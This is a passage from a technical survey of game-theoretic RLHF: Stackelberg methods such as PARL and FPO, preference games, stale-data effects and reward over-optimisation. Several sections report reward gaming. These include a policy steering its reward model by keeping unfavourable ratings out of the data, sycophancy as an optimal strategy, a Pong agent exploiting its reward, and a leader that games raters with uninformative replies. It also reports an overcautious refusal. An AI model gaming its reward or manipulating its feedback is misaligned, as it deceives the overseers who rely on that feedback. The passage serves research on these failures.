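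*PARL* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) reverses the order. The leader chooses the reward parameters, and the follower is the policy that maximises the resulting reward. In the RLHF version, the leader chooses the parameters that best predict raters' choices between trajectories from that optimal policy. The usual method fits the reward to a batch of comparisons that it treats as fixed. PARL also accounts for how changing the reward changes the policy, and therefore the trajectories that raters will compare.

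The reward model's gradient has two parts. One improves its predictions on the current trajectories, as in ordinary reward modelling, and the other measures how the optimal policy would shift if the reward changed. Calculating this shift exactly requires inverting the matrix of second derivatives of the policy's objective. The theory also assumes that each reward has only one optimal policy. The practical algorithm, A-PARL, alternates several policy updates with one reward update. Chakraborty and colleagues report that it needs up to 63% fewer samples on simulated robot tasks.

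But a reward model can make accurate predictions on the policy's trajectories even when those trajectories are bad. In the paragraph example, any positive w makes the policy give long answers, and w = 0.3 predicts their value perfectly. A reward-first leader optimised only for accuracy would settle on w = 0.3, leaving users with a value of 0.6. It could also improve its accuracy by steering the policy towards trajectories whose comparisons are easy to predict. PARL's general form avoids this if its designer can supply a leader's objective that directly measures the quality of behaviour.

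The right order depends partly on which player adapts faster. Gauthier and colleagues justify the policy-first order by assuming that the reward model trains nearly to convergence between policy updates. When human labels arrive slowly, the policy instead makes many updates against one reward model. The reward-first order then describes the timing better, although engineers may still want the policy's training to account for the reward model's next refit.

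Other methods avoid the nested calculation. Like direct preference optimisation, SAIL (Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) uses the relation between a reward and its optimal policy, which lets it reduce the two levels to one. The method in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* adds a penalty whenever the inner problem is not at its optimum. According to Gauthier and colleagues, this method still has to solve the inner problem approximately at every outer step.

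### The steering term

A rollout affects the policy's objective in two ways. It earns a reward now, and its label changes the reward model that will score later rollouts. To calculate the second effect, Gauthier and colleagues start from the fact that the slope of the prediction error is zero at the best fit,

∇_φ L(θ, φ⋆(θ)) = 0.

This holds for every θ, so its derivative with respect to θ is also zero. Writing H for the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L with respect to φ, this gives

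H · dφ⋆/dθ + ∇²_φθ L = 0,  and therefore  dφ⋆/dθ = −H⁻¹ ∇²_φθ L.

The chain rule then gives the leader's total gradient:

dF/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) · dφ⋆/dθ.

The first term is the usual policy gradient, which treats the reward model as fixed. Standard algorithms omit the second, the steering term, even when engineers refit the reward model regularly.

The policy affects the prediction error only by making some rollouts more likely than others. The mixed derivative ∇²_φθ L is therefore an average over rollouts of ∇_φ ℓ(y) · ∇_θ log π(y)ᵀ, where ℓ(y) is the prediction error on output y. This makes it possible to calculate a separate contribution for each rollout, using an influence function from robust statistics:

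I(y) = −H⁻¹ ∇_φ ℓ(y).

I(y) measures how far, and in which direction, the best-fitting parameters move when y gets slightly more weight in the training data. Let ḡ be the average of ∇_φ r over the policy's rollouts, so that ḡ measures how the policy's average score responds to the reward model's parameters. The total gradient is then an ordinary policy gradient with the effective reward

r̃(y) = r(y) + ḡ · I(y).

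The added term estimates how much the label on y would raise or lower the policy's average score after the refit. If the loss is squared error and the true value of y is U(y), the term equals (U(y) − r(y)) · ḡᵀH⁻¹∇_φ r(y). In the paragraph example, this is the error in the score times the number of paragraphs in the answer, times a positive factor that depends on the policy's mix of answers.

| Policy | Answer | True value | Score | Steering term | Effective reward |
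|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half short, half long | short | 1.00 | 0.44 | +0.34 | 0.78 |
| Half short, half long | long | 0.60 | 0.88 | −0.34 | 0.54 |
| 10% short, 90% long | short | 1.00 | 0.32 | +0.35 | 0.67 |
| 10% short, 90% long | long | 0.60 | 0.64 | −0.04 | 0.60 |

Ordinary training follows the scores, so it makes long answers more common whatever the current mix, but the effective reward favours short answers in both cases. Gauthier and colleagues extend the result to Bradley-Terry reward models by averaging the influence of a comparison over rival responses from the reference policy, and the effective reward has the same form.

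### Alignment collapse

Gauthier and colleagues call the failure of ordinary iterative RLHF "alignment collapse". In their account, the reward is the true value plus an error, and the policy gradient can't separate the two. Training therefore shifts the policy towards outputs that the reward model overrates, especially where that model had little training data. The next refit may correct those scores, but by then the policy has moved, and further updates take it to other overrated outputs.

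Their derivation proves that ordinary training follows a different gradient from the leader's. The proof that this difference leads to worse outputs covers only an idealised case, in which the reward model is linear and the policy gives exactly one output, which is always the best response to the current reward. Under these conditions, every output lies along the direction of the reward model's starting weights, so the labels contain no information about other directions. Training moves past the best point on that line and settles at a worse one. The proof doesn't directly describe a language model, because a policy that sampled around its preferred output would collect labels away from the line.

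Their remedy, foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), adds an approximate steering term to the reward. Inverting the Hessian is too expensive for a large network, so FPO replaces it with the identity matrix. It also considers only how training on a rollout changes that rollout's own score, instead of the policy's average score, and uses the current reward model instead of the refitted one. With squared error, the correction becomes

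−(r(y) − U(y)) · ‖∇_φ r(y)‖²,

which lowers the reward of overrated outputs and raises that of underrated ones. A coefficient γ sets its strength.

This version of FPO requires U(y), the value that the reward model is supposed to estimate. Gauthier and colleagues therefore also propose a lookahead version, which uses the change in an output's score between the last two versions of the reward model. If the latest update lowered the score, the reward model was probably overrating that output. The estimate is exact only for a very small update on that same output, but it requires no extra labels.

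### Tests in small environments

The first toy test had a linear reward model and a 50-dimensional output. Only three dimensions affected the true value, which peaked at one target point. Over 300 iterations, ordinary training increasingly exploited the other 47 dimensions, while FPO ended near the target.

However, FPO had a large advantage in this test because it used information about the true value that the baseline lacked. Its reward can be rewritten as a weighted sum of the score and the true value, with weights 1 − γ‖y‖² and γ‖y‖². At the target, with γ = 0.1, these weights are −0.2 and 1.2, so near the solution FPO was optimising the true value almost directly.

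The next test replaced the linear model with a small neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units. The output had ten dimensions, and the true value again peaked at one point. In each of 4,000 iterations, the policy took 15 gradient steps, five new rollouts entered a buffer of 50, and the reward model trained on the buffer. Each rollout stayed for ten iterations, so the oldest came from about 135 policy updates earlier. Ordinary training approached the target and then drifted away, whereas FPO, again with access to the true value, converged close to it. Repeating the experiment with five random seeds gave similar results.

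Gauthier and colleagues then varied the reward model and the buffer while using only ordinary training. Enlarging both hidden layers to 256 units largely eliminated the collapse. With the original network, increasing the buffer from 1 to 500 rollouts did not consistently help, but keeping all past rollouts brought the policy close to the target.

These results weaken the claim that omitting the steering term causes collapse, because ordinary training omitted it in every run and some of those runs went well. Omitting it seems to do serious damage when the reward model is too simple or forgets what it has learned. The buffer result is also a reason not to discard data only because it is old. The true value never changed in this experiment, so old labels remained correct, and they covered outputs the policy might otherwise have returned to.

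The derivation assumes that L is strongly convex in φ, so it curves upwards in every direction and has a single minimum. Gauthier and colleagues checked the network's Hessian at 81 points during training and found a direction of downward curvature every time. FPO's approximation still pointed in nearly the same direction as the formula with the inverse Hessian, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956. But without strong convexity, that formula may not describe how the reward model will respond to a refit, so the similarity is only weak evidence that the approximation is accurate.

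### The language-model test

For a more realistic test, Gauthier and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, for 500 iterations. At each iteration, the policy generated eight short responses to one prompt, and the trainer selected one response and increased its probability. In ordinary training, the trainer selected the response with the highest reward, while in FPO it added a correction before selecting. The reward model was then trained on a comparison between the selected response and one from a frozen copy of Llama.

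The same frozen copy, called the oracle, supplied the preferences in place of a human. One version of FPO used the oracle when choosing responses, but the lookahead version did not. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, then judged the trained models' answers to 817 prompts from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. In the table, wins and losses are for the method named first.

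| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties | Win rate counting ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with oracle vs ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% | 61.3% |
| FPO without oracle vs ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% | 52.5% |
| FPO with oracle vs FPO without | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% | 63.1% |

Engineers could use only the version without the oracle, and its advantage is small. Its one-sided p-value was 0.029, so a two-sided test would give 0.057. These tests measure only the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. All the training used a single random seed, and another run might easily change a gap this small.

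The lookahead estimate worked better than this modest gain might suggest. Its sign agreed with the oracle's about 93% of the time, and using the estimate changed the selected response in 224 of the 500 iterations. Scores on general knowledge tests barely changed under either version of FPO, which is some evidence that the correction did not damage the model's other abilities.

The larger gain, obtained with the oracle, has another plausible explanation. The oracle measured quality by the average log-probability of a response's tokens under the frozen Llama model. The policy started from the same model, so using the oracle favours responses that the policy was likely to give before training. That is similar to a KL penalty, whereas ordinary training selected responses by reward alone. A comparison with ordinary training plus an explicit KL penalty would show whether anticipating the refit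 adds anything.

Some of the truthfulness gain may also come from declining to answer. When asked which common vaccines permanently modify DNA, the model trained with the oracle replied that it could not provide information, while the ordinary model correctly answered that none do. Gauthier and colleagues give this example and note that FPO can be too cautious.

The experiment is also very small and ran on a laptop in about ten hours. Only the reward model's final linear layer was trained. Fitting one linear layer to comparisons is a convex problem, so the experiment avoids much of the difficulty that a full neural network would create for the theory. The policy learned by imitating the best of eight responses, so the experiment does not show whether FPO would work with PPO's many small updates on each batch of rollouts.

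### Can foresight reward manipulation?

A policy that accounts for the next refit might learn to correct the reward model or to corrupt it. Gauthier and colleagues say in their introduction that the optimal policy is "naturally self-correcting", because it discounts overrated outputs. But after deriving the steering term, they note that this term gives a bonus to rollouts that push the reward model towards overestimating their own reward. They also describe sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, as an optimal strategy for a policy that can steer the reward model this way.

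The self-correcting claim holds exactly in one important case. Suppose the reward model adds an adjustable constant to every score, and engineers fit the model by squared error, without regularisation, to accurate ratings of the policy's current outputs. At the best fit, the average score equals the average true value, since otherwise changing the constant would reduce the error. Maximising the average score after the refit therefore also maximises the average true value, so the policy gains nothing by manipulating the reward model.

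This protection disappears if the reward model has no such constant. In the paragraph example, suppose raters value the long answer at 1.2 instead of 0.6, which makes it the better one. If the policy gives long answers 10% of the time, refitting sets w to about 0.88, so long answers score 1.75 and short ones 0.88. Ordinary training would correctly move towards long answers. But the effective reward is 0.82 for long answers and 0.98 for short ones, so the foresighted policy moves away from long answers.

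It does so because ratings of long answers show that 1.75 is too high. Fitting those ratings lowers w, which also lowers the score of the short answers that make up most of the policy's output. By giving fewer long answers, the policy keeps the unfavourable ratings out of the data and raises its average score. Always giving long answers would raise the score further, to 1.2 instead of 1, but small gradient steps from the starting point move the policy towards fewer long answers.

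FPO's approximate correction always has the opposite sign to the error, so it can't reward an output for being overrated. This makes it safer than the exact steering term against the most obvious kind of manipulation. But an overrated output can still be the best one available, and in the same example the approximate correction also favours the worse, short answer unless γ is below 0.375.

Comparisons give less protection than ratings. They leave the constant undetermined, so fitting them doesn't make the average score equal the average true value. Even a perfect fit reproduces the raters' mistakes. If raters overvalue flattery, a reward model that fits their labels perfectly will score it too high, and neither the exact steering term nor FPO would remove the error. Policies with foresight therefore need independent checks on their outputs, using judgements that the reward model never trains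 on.

### Two policies, with the second seeing the first answer

The leader and follower can also be two policies, with no reward model. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2026), the leader answers a prompt, and the follower sees that answer before writing its own. Each policy's payoff is the probability that raters prefer its answer to the other's. Without KL penalties, this is a zero-sum game, but its solution differs from the Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous preference game.

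The difference comes from showing the follower the actual answer. If the follower knew only the leader's probabilities, the minimax theorem would apply and the leader could protect itself by randomising. Once the follower sees the answer, randomising no longer helps, and the leader's best choice is the answer that does best against its strongest rival.

In the earlier three-response cycle, answer b wins 30% of the time against its strongest rival, a, while a and c never win against theirs. The leader therefore always gives b, and the follower replies with a, whereas the Nash equilibrium mixes all three answers. If one answer beats all the others, the leader-follower solution matches the Nash equilibrium, and the follower can do no better than repeat the leader's answer.

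Adding KL penalties makes the Stackelberg solution unique, and unlike the regularised Nash equilibrium, it can be written down in two steps. For each possible first answer, the follower's best policy is its reference policy reweighted by how often each reply would beat that answer. Once those replies are known, finding the leader's policy is an ordinary RLHF problem.

If the raters' preferences don't change, the follower's best reply to a given answer also stays the same when the leader's policy changes. An older leader's answers are therefore still valid training data for the follower, though they may not be the ones it now needs to improve. The leader's target does change, because it depends on the follower's current replies.

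Pásztor and colleagues train both players at once with an algorithm called StackelbergGDA, which gives the follower larger updates so that it adapts faster. One language model plays both roles. When it acts as follower, its prompt includes the first answer and an instruction to improve that answer. The convergence guarantee covers only the average policies in a simplified setting where the algorithm updates every probability directly, so it does not apply to the final language model.

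The method also lets users search for an answer they like. Suppose three equally common groups of users have preferences that form a cycle, and the Nash policy gives each of three answers a third of the time. A user then has a 56% chance of seeing their favourite within two samples and a 70% chance within three. If the follower instead keeps responding to the latest answer, it goes through all three answers in turn, which raises the chances to 67% and 100%.

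To test the method, Pásztor and colleagues built a preference function from HelpSteer2, a dataset of human ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They trained a reward model for each attribute and combined the five models' outputs by vote to compare every pair of answers. Among 20 answers to each prompt, the votes contained a cycle for 57% of prompts. The preference function is therefore a suitable test for cyclic preferences. It is not good evidence of how often people's own preferences are cyclic, because the reward models predicted the ratings with only 59% to 78% accuracy and the researchers chose to weight the votes equally.

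StackelbergGDA was compared with Nash-MD on Qwen2.5 models of three sizes. The table gives the average preference for the first policy named in each column.

| Model size | Leader vs Nash-MD | Follower vs Nash-MD | Follower vs leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 50.3% | 59.4% | 60.5% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 37.7% | 51.1% | 68.7% |
| 3 billion parameters | 36.2% | 49.3% | 68.8% |

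The follower consistently improves on the leader, but its advantage over Nash-MD disappears in the larger models. It also needs two generations per prompt, while Nash-MD needs one. At the smallest size, however, a second attempt alone doesn't explain the gain. When Nash-MD was told to improve its own answer, the judges preferred the new version only 49.3% of the time. The StackelbergGDA follower improved the same Nash-MD answers 60% of the time, even though it had trained only on its own answers.

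On an 8-billion-parameter model, the benefits depended on the benchmark. The supervised starting model had a length-corrected win rate of 8.8% on AlpacaEval 2.0. Training raised this to 35.0% for the leader and 44.6% for the follower, compared with 33.4% for a published version trained with direct preference optimisation. On IFEval, which checks whether answers obey precise instructions, accuracy rose from 67.5% to 71.7% for the leader but fell to 61.9% for the follower. The starting model scored only 59.9% when it played the follower, so the longer prompt may have caused much of the fall.

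The preference function is still a weakness in this game. With equal update sizes for the two players, the 1.5-billion-parameter leader reached 85% preference over its starting model, the highest score in that set of runs. Pásztor and colleagues found that it did so by answering every prompt with a short, uninformative request for more details, which scored well on complexity and verbosity. The 2026 paper *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* examines such weaknesses with a game in which the follower also sees the leader's answer before responding, but the payoff is how much five frozen preference models disagree about the resulting pair.

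## Four kinds of stale data and what each does to the game

Training for any of the three games can reuse rollouts, scores, rivals and labels from earlier updates, and any one of these can be stale while the others are current.

### What each update should estimate

Write π_t for the policy after t updates, π_s for an earlier version, and r_t for the reward that should guide the next update. The policy gradient is an average over current rollouts:

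E r_t(y) · ∇log π_t(y),  with y sampled from π_t.

Policy lag is the number of updates between sampling a rollout and training on it. With a lag of t − s, the update estimates

E r_t(y) · ∇log π_t(y),  with y sampled from π_s.

Suppose a model can give answer A or B, and a single parameter sets the log-odds of A. Both answers have a reward of 1, so the true gradient is zero. If the model now gives A 80% of the time but the rollouts date from when it gave A 50% of the time, the estimated gradient is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, and the update pulls the model back towards its old behaviour. If both rewards were −1, the same rollouts would push it further away. Multiplying each term by the importance ratio π_t(y)/π_s(y) corrects the average but adds noise when the ratios vary widely.

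When a reward is stale, the rollout itself is unaffected, but the update uses its old score r_s(y) instead of the current r_t(y). In the preference game, this happens even if raters never change their minds, because the reward P(y, π_t) depends on the policy. For example, in rock-paper-scissors with a payoff of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, paper earns an average of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 against a policy that plays rock 60% of the time and the other hands 20% each. If the policy later plays scissors 60% of the time and the other hands 20% each, paper earns −0.4, but a stored reward would still be 0.4.

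Relabelling replaces a rollout's stored score with a new one. The reward-model baseline of Swamy and colleagues drew rollouts from a replay buffer and rescored them with the current reward model each time. This worked better than keeping the scores the rollouts received when they entered the buffer.

Stale opponents can undo the benefit of relabelling in the preference game. The update should estimate P(y, π_t), the expected preference for y over the current policy's outputs. If the opponents are old rollouts, it estimates P(y, π_s) instead. In the example, new comparisons of paper with the rock-heavy policy's rollouts would still give 0.4. Weighting the opponents by importance ratios can correct this too. Weighting each old rock by a third and each old scissors by three gives 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. For a language model, the ratio is a product over every token of the opponent's response, so a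 few opponents could dominate the estimate.

Stale comparisons affect the model that supplies the reward. If ℓ(φ; y, y') is the prediction error of a reward model with parameters φ on one pair, the refit should find

φ_t = the φ that minimises E ℓ(φ; y, y'),  with y and y' sampled from π_t,

but with old labels it minimises the same average over pairs from π_s. The labels themselves may still be correct. What has changed is which outputs matter. In the earlier example with one- and two-paragraph answers (which used ratings instead of comparisons), a reward model fitted when half the answers were long scores a long answer at 0.88. By the time 90% of answers are long, a refit would score it at 0.64, much closer to its true value of 0.6. A more flexible reward model could score both lengths correctly and wouldn't need the refit. Old comparisons are therefore most harmful when the reward model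 is too simple or when they barely cover the new outputs.

### Which games suffer from which kind

The table applies these definitions to each game, with ordinary RLHF and a frozen reward model for contrast.

| Setting | Policy lag | Stale rewards | Stale opponents | Stale comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen reward model | yes | no | no | yes, increasingly as the policy moves |
| Two policies competing for preference | yes | yes, after every policy update | yes | only if a learned preference model replaces the raters |
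| Policy against a worst-case reward | yes, for both players | yes, after every reward update | no | yes, as wider uncertainty |
| Policy against a discriminator | yes | yes, after every discriminator update | yes, as old negative examples | no, since it uses demonstrations |
| Policy first, reward model refitted | yes | yes, after every refit | no | yes, because the refit responds to an earlier policy |

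In the worst-case game, policy lag affects both players because each needs the policy's current outputs. Stale comparisons do less damage there, since they mainly make the policy more cautious.

When the policy is the leader and the reward model is the follower, stale comparisons change the game itself. If the comparisons were collected under an earlier policy π_s, the reward model is a best response to π_s instead of the current policy π_t, and the steering term describes a response to π_t that the reward model hasn't made yet.

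The two-policy game is the only one in which rewards are still wrong when the rater is fixed and the memory of past scores is perfect. It is also simple enough that we can calculate the effect of old opponents exactly.

### Opponents that are k updates old

Suppose a single policy learns rock-paper-scissors by exponential weights, but its opponents always come from the policy k updates earlier:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(η P(y, π_{t−k})).

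The minimax winner plays each hand a third of the time. Write the policy as π_t = 1/3 + d_t, where d_t lists the three small deviations. Every hand breaks even against the uniform part of the opponent, so the reward depends only on d_{t−k}. For small deviations and a small learning rate, the update becomes

d_{t+1} = d_t + (η/3) · P d_{t−k},

where P is now the three-by-three table of payoffs.

The deviations add up to zero, so d_t is a point in a plane with the equilibrium at its centre. Multiplying by P/3 rotates that point by a quarter turn and scales its distance from the centre by ω = 1/√3, or about 0.58. With complex numbers, where multiplying by i is a quarter turn, the equation is d_{t+1} = d_t + iηω · d_{t−k}. A solution that changes by the same factor z at each update must satisfy

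z = 1 + iηω · z^(−k).

To first order, the policy rotates by an angle ηω per update. Over the delay it rotates by kηω, so if that angle is small, z^(−k) is about 1 − ikηω. Substituting gives z ≈ 1 + kη²ω² + iηω. The length of z, which is the factor by which the deviation grows, is therefore about

1 + (k + ½) · η²ω².

The ½ appears even with fresh opponents, because each step follows the tangent to a circle and ends slightly outside it. The k appears because the reward is appropriate for an opponent that has since rotated by kηω, so part of each step points directly away from the centre.

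The next table shows how many updates it takes for a small deviation to double when η = 0.1. The last column comes from solving the equation for z without approximation.

| Delay k | Rotation during the delay, kηω | Doubling time, approximate | Doubling time, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 416 | 417 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 139 | 141 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 38 | 47 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 20 | 35 |

The deviation grows by about 20% in each full cycle through the three hands when opponents are fresh, and about sixfold when they are five updates old. The approximation is good for short delays but overstates the growth for long ones.

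This calculation is only an illustration, but a published result supports it. In *Learning from Delayed Feedback in Games via Extra Prediction*, Fujimoto, Abe and Ariu (2025) analysed matching pennies, a two-player game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. They removed the limits on the strategies so the deviation can keep growing. With a delay of k and no prediction, their growth rate per update is (k + ½)(2η)², which is the same formula with ω = 2.

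SPO's queue mixes opponents of different ages. If it holds B rollouts and gains one per update, the rollouts' ages run from 1 to B and average (B + 1)/2. A queue of 10 therefore acts roughly like a delay of 5.5 updates. The product of age and learning rate matters more than age alone, so a queue of 100 may be harmless if the policy hardly changes in 100 updates.

The size of the effect also depends on how strongly preferences cycle. In rock-paper-scissors, each hand always beats the next. If it beat the next only 55% of the time, P and ω would each be a tenth as large, and the growth rate would be a hundredth as large. At η = 0.1 and k = 5, the deviation would then take about 3,800 updates to double. If one response beats every other, it earns a positive reward against any mixture of the others, old or new, and stale opponents mostly slow learning down.

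### Restoring stability

The KL penalty from the regularised game counteracts the growth. With a uniform reference policy, the update used by Nash-MD and INPO multiplies the old deviation by 1 − ηβ before adding the new reward. The net growth per update is then about (k + ½)η²ω² − ηβ, which is negative when

η(2k + 1)ω² < 2β.

At a learning rate of η = 0.1, training against fresh opponents needs a penalty of only about β = 0.017 to be stable. For k = 5, the formula gives a required penalty of 0.18, and the exact equation gives 0.17. With β = 0.1, training is stable against opponents two updates old but not three. An engineer who can't reduce the delay or increase the penalty can lower the learning rate instead. For k = 5 and β = 0.1, η has to be below about 0.05.

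Optimistic updates offer another remedy, but they need adjusting for the delay. ONPO, for example, replaces the latest reward with the forecast 2r_t − r_{t−1}. Fujimoto and colleagues generalise this to

r_{t−k} + n · (r_{t−k} − r_{t−k−1}),

which extends the latest observed trend n steps forwards. In their analysis, the growth rate becomes (k − n + ½) times the same factor as before. Without a delay, n = 1 makes it negative and the policy converges. A delay of one update makes it positive again, so the usual optimistic forecast does no better than exponential weights with fresh opponents. Swamy and colleagues recommend an optimistic algorithm to anyone who needs the last policy to converge. With SPO's queue, whose newest rollout is already one update old, that change alone wouldn't be enough.

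The forecast has to extend beyond the delay. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that with n = k + 1 and a small enough learning rate, the last policies converge to an equilibrium in a class of games that includes two-player zero-sum games. They also tested rock-paper-scissors with unequal payoffs, η = 0.1 and a delay of four. The policies moved away from equilibrium for n = 3 and n = 4, and reached it for n = 5 and n = 6.

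This remedy weakens as the delay grows. In their matching pennies experiments, n = 35 failed to compensate for a delay of 30 even at η = 0.01, because the trend had changed too much. A follow-up, *Linear Convergence in Games with Delayed Feedback via Extra Prediction* (Fujimoto, Abe and Ariu, 2026), calculates how fast the last policies converge in games without limits on the strategies. With n = k + 1, the learning rate in the proof must shrink as 1/k², and the time to reach a given accuracy grows as k⁵, so doubling the delay multiplies the guaranteed time by 32. Predicting about half a delay further ahead allows a larger learning rate, and doubling the delay then multiplies the guaranteed time by only a little more than 4.

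These papers assume players observe their rewards exactly. In RLHF, the rewards are estimates from a limited number of comparisons, and extrapolation magnifies their errors. With k = 5 and n = 6, the forecast is 7r_{t−5} − 6r_{t−6}. If the two estimates have independent errors of equal size, the forecast's error is about nine times as large. A KL penalty avoids this problem but usually moves the equilibrium.

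### Late labels and the average policy

Delay affects the average of all the policies much less than it affects the last policy. In the example with k = 5 and η = 0.1, a policy that starts one percentage point from equilibrium is about six points away after one cycle. The average over that cycle is only 0.8 points away, because deviations in opposite directions largely cancel.

A more general argument uses regret. The best rival's margin over the average policy equals the regret per round, and this holds however the algorithm chose its policies. With a delay of k, exponential weights eventually uses every reward, but at any time it is missing the latest k. Each missing reward would have changed the log-probabilities by an amount of order η, so the delay costs at most about kη per round. Over T rounds with N possible responses, the total regret is of order

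(log N)/η + (k + 1)ηT.

The first term is the regret from learning slowly, and the second is the regret from overshooting and delay. Choosing the learning rate η to balance them gives a regret of order √((k + 1) T log N), or √((k + 1) log N / T) per round. The per-round regret shrinks to zero as training continues, provided η is small enough for the delay. If η stays fixed, the second term leaves an error that extra rounds don't remove.

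Labels from human raters usually come back in batches. Suppose the policy stays frozen while raters label B comparisons, one per round, and then makes one update with all of them. There are T/B updates, and each one handles B rounds' worth of reward. Leaving out the constants and log N, the regret is of order

B · √(T/B) = √(BT),

and the regret per round is of order √(B/T). The batch size therefore only needs to grow more slowly than T. That is less strict than the √T limit that Swamy and colleagues state for SPO without deriving it. Their limit would follow from a looser regret bound of B√T.

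The two conditions can lead to different plans. A project might increase its total from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million and its batches from 1,000 to 1 million. The batches are larger than √T throughout, yet √(B/T) falls only from 0.32 to 0.1. The improvement is slow because the bound depends on the number of policy updates, which has risen only from 10 to 100. Larger batches reduce the noise in each update but don't make up for having too few updates.

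The theory of delayed feedback also covers irregular delays, such as when raters return their labels out of order. *Optimal Learning in Games with Arbitrary Delays* (Esposito, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2026) traces the theory back to Weinberger and Ordentlich, who studied constant delays in 2002. For a delay of k rounds, they ran k + 1 copies of the learner in rotation, so that each copy receives its feedback before its next turn. With k = 5, this would mean training six language models, each on a sixth of the data. Quanrud and Khashabi showed in 2015 that a single learner can instead apply late gradients when they arrive. If D is the sum of all the delays, its regret is of order √(T + D), and no algorithm can improve on that rate against an arbitrary opponent.

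This formula also applies to batches. In a batch of B rounds, the first label arrives B − 1 rounds late and the last arrives with no delay. The total delay over T rounds is therefore T(B − 1)/2, which again gives a regret per round of order √(B/T).

Esposito and colleagues prove a faster rate when both players use their algorithm in a smooth zero-sum game: the duality gap of the average policies is of order (m + 1)/T, where T is the number of rounds and m is the largest number awaiting feedback at once. Ignoring constants, a million rounds in batches of 1,000 would give a gap of about 0.001 instead of 0.03. The algorithm doesn't need to know the delays in advance. Standard optimistic methods penalise movement away from the latest policy, but a gradient that has just arrived may belong to a much older one. The new algorithm therefore penalises distance from several earlier policies, including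 those whose feedback has just arrived.

Applying it to RLHF would be difficult because it requires exact gradients, and noisy labels alone would normally leave an error of order 1/√T. It would also require storing several earlier policies.

The fast rate also requires both players to use feedback from the same rounds. This could be a problem when a policy plays against a reward model, since the policy may receive its scores within seconds while the reward model waits days for labels. When the delays differ, the players can share which rounds' feedback has arrived, and each can wait to use a round's feedback until both have it. The guarantee then depends on the sum of the two delays, and a fast policy would have to give up much of its speed to keep that guarantee.

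### Fictitious play

Old opponents are not always harmful. Fictitious play trains each policy against all its predecessors, so by round 1,000 the average opponent is about 500 rounds old, yet the average policy still converges.

In rock-paper-scissors, fictitious play that starts with rock, and switches hands only when another would do strictly better, plays rock once, paper 3 times, scissors 6 times, rock 9 times, paper 12 times and scissors 15 times. After these 46 rounds, the average policy is 22% rock, 33% paper and 46% scissors. Rock does best against this average, with a margin of 0.13. The runs keep getting longer, but the margin shrinks as about 0.8/√T, where T is the number of rounds. The latest policy never improves, because it always plays a single hand and so always loses to one of the other two.

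Exponential weights is more closely related to fictitious play than it appears. Multiplying all its updates together gives

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_1(y) · exp(ηt · P(y, p̄_t)),

where p̄_t is the equal mixture of the first t policies. Each policy is therefore a softened best response to all its predecessors, although every update uses only the current opponent. Older opponents are already represented in the policy's probabilities. In both methods, each past opponent counts exactly once.

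Mixing up the two methods breaks this rule. If an engineer modified SPO so that its queue never discarded a rollout, hoping to get fictitious play, the policy would still take a small step from its current position each time, so the first opponents would count again in every update. After 100 updates, the first opponent would have a total weight of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100, or about 5.2, and the latest a weight of 0.01. In rock-paper-scissors with η = 0.1, a small deviation from the equilibrium would double in roughly 40 updates, about ten times as fast as with fresh opponents. To get fictitious play from the same queue, the engineer would have to train the policy to a full best response before adding each new rollout, and use the mixture of all the policies instead of the last one.

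Using old opponents in place of the current policy to estimate P(y, π_t) is therefore an error, because the update is then computed against a policy that is no longer current. Old opponents do belong in the method when the objective is defined against past policies and each one has its intended weight. ONPO, the optimistic method of Zhang and colleagues, also uses old opponents deliberately, in a forecast that affects only one choice of policy, so the forecast's error doesn't build up from round to round.

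A training pipeline can need both old and current policies as opponents. It might keep rollouts from old policies to check that the current policy still beats them, but use only fresh rollouts to estimate the current policy's reward against itself. Each stored rollout therefore needs a record of which policy produced it. If the pipeline uses importance ratios to reweight rollouts, it must also store each rollout's probability under the policy that produced it.

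## Reward models trained on old comparisons

As training changes the policy, its outputs become less like the ones raters compared, a change statisticians call distribution shift. The reward model therefore scores them less reliably.

Training makes the policy drift towards outputs that the reward model overrates. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 equally good responses. For the 990 that resemble the comparisons, the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. For the ten unfamiliar ones, the standard deviation is 1. If the errors are normally distributed around zero, the highest-scoring response is an unfamiliar one about 99% of the time, and its score is about 1.5 points too high on average. A policy that maximises the score would therefore nearly always choose one of the responses that the reward model overrates most, even though the model is accurate on 99% of them.

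### Over-optimisation

Researchers call the result reward over-optimisation. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the usual pattern, in which the learned reward almost always keeps rising while true quality improves for a time and then often gets worse.

Measuring true quality throughout training would take too many human judgements, so in 2023 Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the human raters with a large "gold" reward model. They fit a smaller reward model to comparisons labelled by the gold model, trained a policy on the smaller model, and used the gold model to measure the policy's true quality. They found that larger reward models and more comparisons reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Most later experiments use the same arrangement. Its main limitation is that the gold model gives every response a fixed score, so the preferences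 it generates can't be cyclic.

Christiano and colleagues had seen a version of the problem in 2017, when they tested a reward model trained only on comparisons from the start of training. In the video game Pong, the reward model captured only part of the task, and the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without learning to score any, which produced extremely long rallies. The researchers concluded that collecting feedback throughout training prevents the policy from exploiting such weaknesses. Later experiments support the weaker claim that new feedback reduces the exploitation.

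### How old comparisons misweight the fit

Old comparisons can mislead a reward model even when every label is correct. Suppose raters prefer two-paragraph answers to one-paragraph answers 75% of the time, prefer two paragraphs to three 75% of the time, and have no preference between one and three. A reward model whose score can only rise or fall steadily with length can't represent these preferences.

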